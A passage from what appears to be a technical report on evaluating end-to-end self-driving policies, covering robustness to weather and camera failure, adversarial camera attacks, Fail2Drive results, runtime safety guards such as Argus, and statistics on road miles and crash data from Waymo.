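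|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 2 | Steering swung wildly from the start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3 | Steered too little on a bend |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | None | Finished |
| Contrast equalisation | 0.65 | None | Finished, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 3 | Steered too much |
| Objects pasted on the image | 0.25 | 3 | Steered too much |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 5 | Collided after 96% of the route |

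The rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56, so offline error only partly predicts failure. On the recorded drive, raindrops caused more than twice the mean squared steering error that JPEG compression did, but only the compression caused a failure on the road.

The passes are weak evidence. The testers apparently drove each combination once, and a single clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. They also stopped at the first success, which assumes that lower levels are easier. For an edge-detection filter, the offline error was largest at the lowest level, yet they drove the car only at the highest. Where the error doesn't rise steadily with the level, a tester should drive the car at every level.

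Simulating fog and rain took too long for the live test. Fog took 288 ms per image, and the limit was 33 ms.

In a further experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the policy on the original images plus one altered copy of each. They tested the original and retrained policies on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, driving into the sun and with real raindrops, running each policy three times in each condition. The retrained policy finished all 12 drives and the original finished one. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the retraining very probably helped. But 12 drives without a failure only show that the failure rate in such conditions is below about 22%, and all of them were on the street where the policy was trained.

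The car could also run a modular LiDAR pipeline. One kind of noise left at least 94% of the pipeline's detections intact even at the worst of three levels, but the car failed at every level. Parked cars that briefly disappeared from the detector's output may have confused the planner. Even in a modular system, a detector that does well when tested alone may not be good enough for the vehicle.

### When a camera fails

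A camera failure can cause opposite errors in different driving policies. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines two planners, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions that include weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. After a camera failure, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy false detections.

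UniAD's failure may be harder to notice, because an empty list of objects looks the same as an empty road. A collision check like SparseDrive's would find no collision on any path. ST-P3's false detections could make the car brake or swerve for objects that aren't there. A monitor that looks for implausible objects might catch ST-P3's failure but would miss UniAD's. A developer therefore needs to know which way its policy fails.

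The thesis also describes a predictor that uses the policy's intermediate outputs to estimate how much the risk has risen. Predictors trained on severe conditions worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. A developer who tunes such a predictor should therefore include the worst conditions in the range.

Open-loop tests are particularly unsuitable for assessing robustness to camera failure. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that blanking the images raised its planner's average displacement error on nuScenes from 0.59 to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. The planner thus avoided collisions more than 98% of the time without any images, which reflects the weakness of the test more than the ability of the planner. Stopping would have been the right response, but it would have increased the displacement error.

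A second source of information can help if it doesn't fail at the same time as the cameras. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a planner that also retrieves stored visual information about the car's location. The paper reports that fingerprints and other marks on the camera images reduced this planner's score less than the baseline's on NAVSIM's difficult scenes. The planner also did better than the baseline when the stored information was corrupted.

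### Why a robust policy slows down in fog

Many robustness tests reward a policy for keeping its plan unchanged. That is right for a fingerprint on the lens but wrong for fog, where the car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see:

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking begins, $a$ the deceleration and $d$ the visibility. With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 90 km/h needs 87.5 m to stop. If visibility falls to 50 m, the car has to slow to about 64 km/h to be able to stop within that distance. Fog may also lengthen the delay. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that bad weather and hidden objects can delay detection as well as cause errors. An extra half-second of delay would lower the safe speed to about 58 km/h.

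A test that requires the plan to stay the same when visibility drops would pass a policy that continued at 90 km/h and fail one that slowed to 55 km/h. A better test uses the formula to set a maximum speed for each visibility. It also sets a minimum speed, so a policy that drives very slowly on a clear road fails too.

There is little published evidence on whether end-to-end policies slow down in fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues' car couldn't change speed, and three planners in the Check-Up sped up when the images were darkened. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal) describes a driving system with a cautious state that reduces speed, but the system responds to hazard messages from outside the vehicle. An assessor should therefore ask the developer for closed-loop measurements of speed at each level of visibility.

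### Deliberate attack

Claiming that a policy is robust to attack requires describing the attacker, including what they know about the policy, which inputs they can alter and by how much. Otherwise the worst case is undefined.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could disturb the cameras but had no access to the policy. They tested TransFuser and InterFuser, two policies that combine several kinds of sensor, on one 1.1 km route in CARLA with dense traffic. The attacks blurred the images, distorted their colours, or made small changes intended to create false objects. The other sensors worked normally.

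Blurring every image lowered TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only about two images a second still lowered TransFuser's score to 36 and InterFuser's to 70. TransFuser's working LiDAR evidently didn't protect it. Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's safety controller for its smaller losses, but the controller's caution also made the car drive so slowly that it ran out of time, which is why InterFuser scored only 74 without blurring.

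The other attacks gave erratic results. When the colour distortion affected every fourth image, TransFuser scored 13 at low severity and 100 at medium and high severity. InterFuser scored 100 in several attacked runs, well above its undisturbed score. With one route and apparently one run per setting, differences like these could easily be chance. The collapse under continuous blur is much more convincing, but we can't tell from these results which attack is worst in general.

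Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that correctly classified all 4,450 of its test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks. They had trained it on the same three attacks, and they acknowledge that they didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it.

A model's accuracy on undisturbed data doesn't show how well it resists disturbances. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models that plan paths through real intersections. All had similarly low displacement errors, but deliberately chosen disturbances affected some far more than others. The tests were offline, so they don't show which model would have crashed.

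### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can establish a worst case that testing can't. For a steering network $f$ and a recorded image $x$, a typical claim would be

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le 1^\circ\quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

In words, if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the steering changes by at most one degree. One way to prove this is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network can take. This method is fast, but the ranges grow too wide because it treats the units separately. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1.

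Examining the cases separately gives tighter limits. A network with 64 units, each either on or off, has up to $2^{64}$ cases, or about 18 billion billion. Good algorithms rule out most cases without checking each one, but a single early layer of a camera network can have hundreds of thousands of units.

Apart from the problem of size, the claim is limited to one decision in the neighbourhood of one image, and a raindrop changes some pixels by far more than a small $\varepsilon$. A developer who says that a camera policy is formally verified should therefore state which images and which changes to them the proof covers, and what it guarantees about the output.

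Distributionally robust imitation learning builds a worst case into training. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, start from states $x_k$ on the expert's path and train the policy to match the expert in the surrounding states too. Leaving out some further terms, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,\max_k\;\sup_{\nu:\,W_2(\nu,x_k)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\lVert\pi(y)-\pi^*(y)\rVert$$

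Here $\nu$ is a distribution over possible states $y$, and $W_2$ is their root-mean-square distance from $x_k$. The policy $\pi$ must stay close to the expert $\pi^*$ even under the worst distribution within $\rho$ of $x_k$, such as one caused by wind or a heavier load. While the system runs, an adaptive controller estimates the disturbance and counteracts it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the real system's states within a known distance of the mathematical model's states for a fixed length of time.

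The method has demanding conditions. The engineer must know the linear part of how the system moves, and the unknown part must be smooth and act through the same channels as the controls. The expert must be stable under small errors. Training also requires information about how the expert's action would change with the state, which recordings of human drivers don't supply. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan demonstrated the method on a simulated drone.

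A bound can also exist and still be too large to use. One step of their argument limits the effect of random disturbances by

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{k+1}\rVert^2\le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2+s^2$$

where $e_k$ is the deviation, $s$ is the typical disturbance per step and $L$ is the most by which one step can stretch a difference. With $L=0.9$, the typical deviation never exceeds 2.3 times $s$. With $L=1.02$, the limit after 100 steps is 36 times $s$, and it keeps growing. As with the Lyapunov certificate, this approach could help to justify the controller that follows a planned path. It doesn't cover a policy that has to find the path from camera images.

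### New cities and new vehicles

Moving a policy to another vehicle changes the camera's view of the road. Suppose the policy estimates a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon her feet appear. For a camera at height $h$ and a pedestrian at distance $d$, the slope down to her feet is $h/d$. If the policy trained in a van with the camera at 2 m and now drives a car with the camera at 1.5 m, a pedestrian 30 m away appears at a slope of 0.05. In the van, that slope corresponded to a distance of 40 m, so the policy would brake too late unless the developer corrected for the new height or retrained the policy. Steering and brakes also differ between vehicles, so the recovery tests need repeating.

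A new city may have different signs, road markings and driving habits, so testing a policy on unseen scenes from one city can't show whether it copes with another. Lin and colleagues tested their method for adapting existing policies partly on 70 scenes it hadn't trained on, but these came from the same Boston and Singapore dataset as the training scenes. On scenes of the kind it had trained on, the method raised UniAD's average route completion from 39.4% to 93.6%. Neither test shows how the adapted policy would drive in a city outside the dataset, such as Naples. The Check-Up compared right-hand traffic in Boston with left-hand traffic in Singapore, and many of the values it measured in one city didn't hold in the other.

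Claims that a policy has driven in hundreds of new cities without retraining need careful reading. A city might count after one short drive on a route the company chose. "Without retraining" might mean only that the company collected no new data there, even though the policy had already trained on neighbouring cities with the same signs. There may also have been a safety driver, in which case a clean record is due to the driver as much as to the policy.

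Suppose a policy drives for an hour in each of 500 cities, with a safety driver and no crashes. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the crash rate across all the cities is below one per 167 hours. For any single city, we can conclude only that the rate is below three crashes an hour. To draw any conclusions about driverless use, the company would have to report every takeover and estimate what would have happened without it.

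The number of cities matters for estimating the share of cities where the policy would fail. If an assessor picks 60 cities at random and the policy passes a thorough test in each, it would probably fail in fewer than 5% of the cities the assessor could have picked. The cities on a promotional tour aren't a random sample, so they don't support this estimate. Independent evidence would be convincing if an outside body chose the cities and routes after the developer had frozen the software, and recorded every takeover. The academic tests of transfer are far too small to replace such a test.

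### Unfamiliar situations: Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA to measure how policies handle unfamiliar conditions. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other keeps the same road, traffic and destination but changes one thing. The changes fall into 17 classes, including animals in place of pedestrians, obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and completely blocked roads. Developers are not allowed to train policies on these changes.

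*BLUE* (2026), a later paper on language in driving policies, gives the relative change as $100(M_{\text{gen}}-M_{\text{ID}})/M_{\text{ID}}$, where $M_{\text{ID}}$ is the result on the familiar routes and $M_{\text{gen}}$ the result on the altered ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested a rule-based expert and seven learned policies, each with three random seeds.

| Policy | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
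|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| ORION | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The learned policies' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Judging policies by relative change alone favours weak ones. ORION has the smallest drop of the seven but finishes fewer than half of the altered routes, so an assessor should base the pass mark on the success rate on the altered routes.

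PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator, so better perception alone wouldn't solve the problem. In one construction scenario, removing the traffic cones and leaving only the large warning sign lowered its combined score from 100 to 0. Apparently it had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked road. The rule-based expert shows that the routes can be driven safely, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so its result isn't evidence that rules work better in unexpected conditions.

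The drop in score depended heavily on the kind of change. The four strongest learned policies lost only 7.2% of their combined score when something they should slow down for looked different, and little when the change was irrelevant to the drive. They lost 33.6% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and 53.6% when the situation called for an unfamiliar manoeuvre. When a small group of people walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. Its written output sometimes described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

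In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four policies fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose LiDAR measures distance and is unaffected by the picture. The wall results come from only five route pairs, and the other single-class results also come from few scenes, since 17 classes share 100 pairs.

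A lower score doesn't always mean more dangerous driving. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers partly covered the signs, because the car stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. Evaluators need the recordings to distinguish such cases from collisions.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. That is reasonable for policies trained in CARLA, but a policy trained on real images could fail in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) instead used more than 500 segments of recorded real traffic and made other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly. UniAD and VAD both did notably worse in these situations than in steady traffic.

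When policies failed in unfamiliar situations on Fail2Drive, they mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting, which matters especially for driverless use. Even after detecting a vehicle blocking the road, TransFuser++ planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

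## What runtime safeguards add

In the TransFuser++ crash on Fail2Drive, a second program could have compared the plan with the detected vehicle and applied the brakes. Such a runtime safeguard, or guard, is a separate mechanism in the vehicle that checks, limits or replaces what the policy proposes. (Test-time causal masking is different, because it alters what the planner receives and leaves the resulting plan unchecked.)

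A developer who adds a runtime guard has to show that the guard recognises the policy's unsafe proposals in time, replaces them with safe ones, and doesn't create new dangers by intervening when the policy was right. If the guard does this, the policy itself doesn't have to be safe every time. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

Testers should run the earlier stability, causality and robustness tests both with and without the guard to see how much the vehicle depends on it. If a car yields to pedestrians only because the guard brakes, the policy is still faulty, and any pedestrian the guard misses is in danger.

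### Rules and safe distances

The simplest guards turn a traffic rule into a limit on the car's commands. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2ad}$$

Here $a$ is the braking deceleration and $d$ is the remaining distance. With 12 m left and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the limit is about 11 m/s. If the car is doing 14 m/s and the policy commands more throttle, the guard brakes instead.

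Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, sets minimum distances to other road users. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* uses a version of it for a vehicle ahead that is moving in the same direction:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_o^2}{2a_o}+v\,\delta$$

The first term is the car's braking distance. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which has speed $v_o$ and deceleration $a_o$. The third is how far the car travels during the delay $\delta$ before its brakes act. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the car brakes at 5 m/s², the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the delay is half a second, the safe distance is 40 − 25 + 10 = 25 m.

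That figure depends heavily on the inputs. If worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 35 m. If the guard overestimates the other vehicle's speed by 2 m/s, it will accept a gap of about 20 m. The formula offers no protection from a vehicle the sensors miss.

### Five rules on familiar and unfamiliar routes

The neuro-symbolic guard in the same paper applies five such rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering that is too sharp for the speed. It works on TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser that uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, and it needs no retraining. At each step, the guard reads the radar returns and the policy's detections, overhead map and planned path. Each rule limits either throttle and brake or steering, and the guard picks the allowed command closest to the one the policy proposed.

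The obstacle rule applies only to objects within a corridor around the planned path, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't trigger braking. One channel uses recognised objects, while a second uses radar alone and reacts to anything solid. In one of the paper's examples, the policy accelerated towards a wall painted to look like a road, and the radar channel stopped the car.

| Measure | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
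|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes (%) | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Driving score on familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Success on altered routes (%) | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score on altered routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision (%) | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Routes with a vehicle collision (%) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object (%) | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Routes with an infraction for driving too slowly (%) | 72.3 | 92.0 |

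The guard substantially improved results on altered routes but made little difference to success on familiar ones. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 53%" in collisions refers to collisions with pedestrians. If the percentages are shares of 300 runs (100 altered routes with three random seeds), the number of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 to 9. The results without the guard come from the public leaderboard, while those with it come from the developers' own runs, so running both on the same machines would have been a cleaner comparison.

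The paper doesn't count needless interventions directly, but it treats the drop in performance on familiar routes as their effect. The drop was larger on Bench2Drive, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, or from about two failures to about 11 on 220 routes.

The guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it can't find another route. In one run, the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard kept the car stopped until time ran out. The benchmark records this as a timeout. Whether stopping would be safe on a real road depends on where the car stopped.

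### Correcting the whole path

Model predictive control, introduced earlier as the expert for the small indoor car, can steer around an obstacle as well as brake. Used as a guard, it looks for the path closest to the policy's that meets a set of hard limits:

$$\min_{u}\sum_k\lVert x_k-\hat x_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; \text{dist}(x_k,O_k)\ge d_{\min}$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the policy's planned position at step $k$ and $x_k$ is the corrected one. The function $f$ describes how the car responds to command $u_k$, and $O_k$ is the space that obstacles are predicted to occupy. UniAD's optimiser is similar, but it only penalises a path for being close to an obstacle.

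Hard limits can leave no solution, for instance when a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead. The developer therefore has to define a fallback, which will usually be full braking. Requiring every accepted path to end with the car stationary in a safe place also helps, because the car can then finish the last accepted path if the next calculation fails.

### Argus: a monitor with its own driver

Some guards monitor the policy and hand control to a simpler driver when they predict trouble. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a guard of this kind with the driving policies TCP, UniAD and VAD. The guard has its own perception network, which builds an overhead view from the car's cameras. It projects the movement of the car and other road users three seconds ahead, enlarging the boxes around vehicles over time to allow for prediction errors. It checks for collisions, missed stop signals and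 stalling.

With the settings chosen for UniAD, Argus takes over from the policy when four of the last five checks find the same hazard, either a collision or a stop signal. Its fallback driver plans a path around fixed obstacles and adjusts its speed to whichever vehicle, pedestrian or signal ahead requires the lowest speed. Argus returns control to the policy after 20 checks in a row find no hazard.

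These are the results on Bench2Drive. The last column replaces camera perception with exact data from the simulator.

| Policy | Success alone / with Argus (%) | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6 / 32.7 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1 / 39.6 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3 / 39.1 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions, but the guarded policies still crashed four or five times per kilometre in these deliberately hazardous scenarios. Exact data helped only a little, so better perception wouldn't prevent most of the remaining collisions. The paper's headline 150% improvement in driving score is the average of a 54% gain on Bench2Drive and a 247% gain on 20 long routes. On those routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no policy finished a route.

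Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. By this definition, Argus took over before 94% of violations, and 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The definition doesn't make clear how to classify a takeover that prevented a violation. But the collision rate fell by only half even though a takeover preceded 94% of violations, which suggests that the fallback driver often failed to avoid the hazard.

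The safeguard's performance depends heavily on its trigger setting. In tests with UniAD on ten routes, taking over at the first warning missed no violations, but 70% of takeovers were unnecessary. Waiting for eight warnings in ten checks missed half the violations. With the chosen setting, UniAD had no collisions on those ten routes but 4.9 per kilometre on the full set of 220, so a clean result on ten routes is weak evidence of safety.

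Two details of Argus would need attention before it was used in a real car. Each check with camera perception takes about 365 milliseconds on the hardware used, so four consecutive checks take nearly 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 m. A simulator can be paused during the calculation, but on the road the car and the traffic around it keep moving. The fallback driver's speed model also uses a "comfortable" deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what a road car can manage on dry tarmac. The paper's formal guarantee against rear-end collisions depends on accurate perception and an accurate model of the car, so it wouldn't hold with that value.

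Runtime guards can also help modular driving systems. On Bench2Drive, the success rate of Apollo, a modular system, rose from 12.7% to 36.8% with Argus and to 30.5% with REDriver, which corrects Apollo's paths to comply with traffic rules.

### Shared mistakes and needless braking

Suppose a policy makes one unsafe proposal every 10,000 km and a guard catches 90% of them. If the guard's failures are independent of the policy's, one unsafe proposal gets through every 100,000 km. Now suppose 30% of the unsafe proposals come from a perception error that the guard shares and can't catch, while it still catches 90% of the rest. The share that gets through is

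$$0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.37$$

or one every 27,000 km. A better guard hardly helps. Catching 99% of the rest would extend the interval only to about 33,000 km, whereas halving the shared errors to 15% would extend it to about 43,000 km.

The guards described above share sensors or outputs with the policies they check. The five-rule guard uses TFv6's detections, and it brakes less firmly when TFv6 detects a red light with low confidence. Its radar channel doesn't need to recognise an object, but it ignores anything outside the corridor around the policy's planned path. Argus has a separate perception network but uses the same cameras as the policy, so mud on a lens could affect both systems. A guard that relied on UniAD's object list would be useless after a camera failure, when the list is empty.

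Needless interventions matter more as the policy improves. In the same example, a guard that brakes needlessly once every 100 km does so a hundred times for each unsafe proposal. If one needless stop in a thousand causes a rear-end collision, the guard causes one crash per 100,000 km. Over that distance, it catches nine of the ten unsafe proposals if its failures are independent. If one in ten of those nine would have ended in a crash, the guard prevents 0.9 crashes, slightly fewer than it causes. For Argus, 36% of takeovers were reported as unnecessary, and that share would be far higher with a policy that rarely needed help.

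### Waymo and Wayve

Waymo and Wayve disagree about whether an end-to-end policy needs such a guard. Waymo told Reuters, in a report reprinted by Claims Journal, that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also mentions such a layer.

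Because this layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, not just fixed rules, it needs its own validation. Waymo doesn't report in its 2026 account how often the layer intervenes or misses a hazard, or whether it has separate inputs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, but he gives no figures. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour the company's head start.

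Wayve argues that nobody can write rules for every unusual situation. Its vice president of AI told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such cases, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. According to Reuters, Wayve's end-to-end system produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall says that combining rules with learning can give "the worst of both worlds". But he also says that more data alone won't remove the network's errors, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe. Wayve's statements leave open how far the safety map could fail together with the rest of the network.

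The Fail2Drive result counts somewhat against the brittleness argument, because the five rules helped most on the unfamiliar routes. A rule against driving into solid objects applies to an elephant as well as to a van. The case where the car got stuck on its way into the oncoming lane supports Wayve's position. But the test covered only one policy with one guard in a simulator, and neither company's system was tested. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either approach safer.

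Road records can't settle the question yet. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026), Wayve's 15 licensed London vehicles were to start with safety drivers, while Waymo's cars run without them. The companies also differ in their use of maps, their sensors and the cities they serve. It would be more useful to test each company's policy with and without a separate guard in the same unusual situations, chosen by an outside body. Wayve could also run a guard on the road in shadow mode, recording what the guard would have done without letting it act. The results would support Wayve if nearly all the guard's proposed interventions turned out to be needless or harmful, and Waymo if the guard would have prevented more serious failures than it caused.

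### What an assessor should measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of unsafe proposals after which the vehicle still crashes or breaks a rule | Counting a takeover as a success even if the car then crashes |
| False interventions | Number per 1,000 km of ordinary driving, with the force of the braking | Reporting only the share of takeovers that were unnecessary |
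| Reaction time | Time from when the hazard becomes detectable to when the brakes act, on the vehicle's own computer | An average that hides the slowest cases |
| Independence of inputs | How often the guard and policy fail together when testers degrade each sensor or shared network output | Separate software that uses the same cameras |
| Safety of the fallback | Runs that start from the positions and speeds at which the guard actually takes over | Counting any stop as safe, even in a live traffic lane |

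A tester needs 29 independent catches in a row to show with 95% confidence that a guard catches at least 90% of unsafe proposals, and 299 to show that it catches at least 99%. A good policy rarely makes that many mistakes in testing, so developers often insert unsafe paths themselves. This checks the rules and the fallback, but the guard's perception is usually working normally during these tests, so they miss cases where the policy and the guard fail together. The test set should therefore include the policy's own recorded failures, replayed with the original sensor data. The developer also has to repeat the measurements after retraining the policy, even if the guard is unchanged, because the new version may make mistakes that the guard is worse at catching.

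## What road miles and investigations can show

Road driving is the only test with real streets, drivers and consequences. But serious crashes are rare, so even a long record without one may provide little evidence of how likely they are. Crash reports and official investigations can show how a system failed in particular cases, but seldom how often it fails.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

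Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated the distance in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no worse than that is

$$n\approx\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million}$$

with 95% confidence. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

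Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 44. Chance can easily add 11 deaths to the fleet's count, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time. According to the same paper, such estimates use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That matters for a new fleet with only a few fatal crashes, but the rule of three doesn't depend on this approximation.

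The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, since deaths in the same crash aren't independent. By the blog's figures, counting crashes raises the required distance by about 9%.

### Injuries and near misses

Injury rates can be compared after fewer miles than death rates because injuries are more common. The RAND report puts the US rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. Similarly, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events, such as minor collisions, but not in the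 rate of severe ones.

Inferring deaths from injuries requires a further assumption:

$$\text{deaths per mile}=\text{injuries per mile}\times\text{deaths per injury}$$

For US drivers, about 1.4% of injuries are fatal. If a driverless fleet has 80% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, but 7% of its injuries are fatal, both have the same death rate per mile.

A learned policy could plausibly have such a pattern if it avoided nearly all the low-speed bumps that inattentive people have but occasionally failed to brake at all, as TransFuser++ did in Fail2Drive. Predicting deaths from near misses also requires an assumption about how often near misses turn into crashes. A policy that always passes cyclists too closely may have thousands of near misses and few collisions, while another may drive into a wall without having had any near misses. A developer who uses minor events to predict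 deaths should therefore report impact speeds as well as counts, and show that the severe events observed so far fit the prediction.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the largest published body of driverless crash data. Its researchers take the crashes from reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the two main studies, both by Kusano and others. In 7.1 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55% fewer crashes reported to police.

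The second study, which is peer-reviewed, covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

A comparison with human drivers depends as much on the human benchmark as on the mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) says that the first study corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The correction for unreported crashes is hard to check. If the true number of human injury crashes were a third lower than the benchmark assumes, an 80% reduction would shrink to 70%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, warns against comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes difficult ones. It adds that a lower total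 can hide a transfer of risk, for instance from passengers to pedestrians.

Dividing crashes by type makes such a transfer visible, but it leaves fewer crashes in each group. If the benchmark predicts 200 crashes and the fleet has 30, the reduction is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 90%. With 20 predicted and three observed, the reduction is the same, but the interval widens to 56% to 97%. An assessor should therefore check the interval for each type of crash, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists. These intervals treat the benchmark as exact, so uncertainty about human crashes would widen them.

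Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. These were third-party liability claims, so they mostly reflect crashes for which somebody held the car responsible.

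*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) doesn't need mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types in the driverless crash reports that all companies filed between 2021 and 2024 with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The pattern agrees with the reductions Waymo reported, but the mix of crash types can't show whether total crashes went up or down.

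Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. At the national rate, human driving would result in about two deaths over 200 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would only establish an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Conclusions about deaths therefore still rest largely on inference, although the evidence on injuries is strong.

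All these figures describe Waymo's complete system, including its maps, rules and checking layer, so they can't show how much of the reduction comes from the learned policy. They would support a claim about an end-to-end policy without those parts only if Waymo published how often those parts had prevented a crash. The studies are more useful to other developers as an example of the evidence a fleet can collect.

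### Tesla: what is alleged and what investigators found

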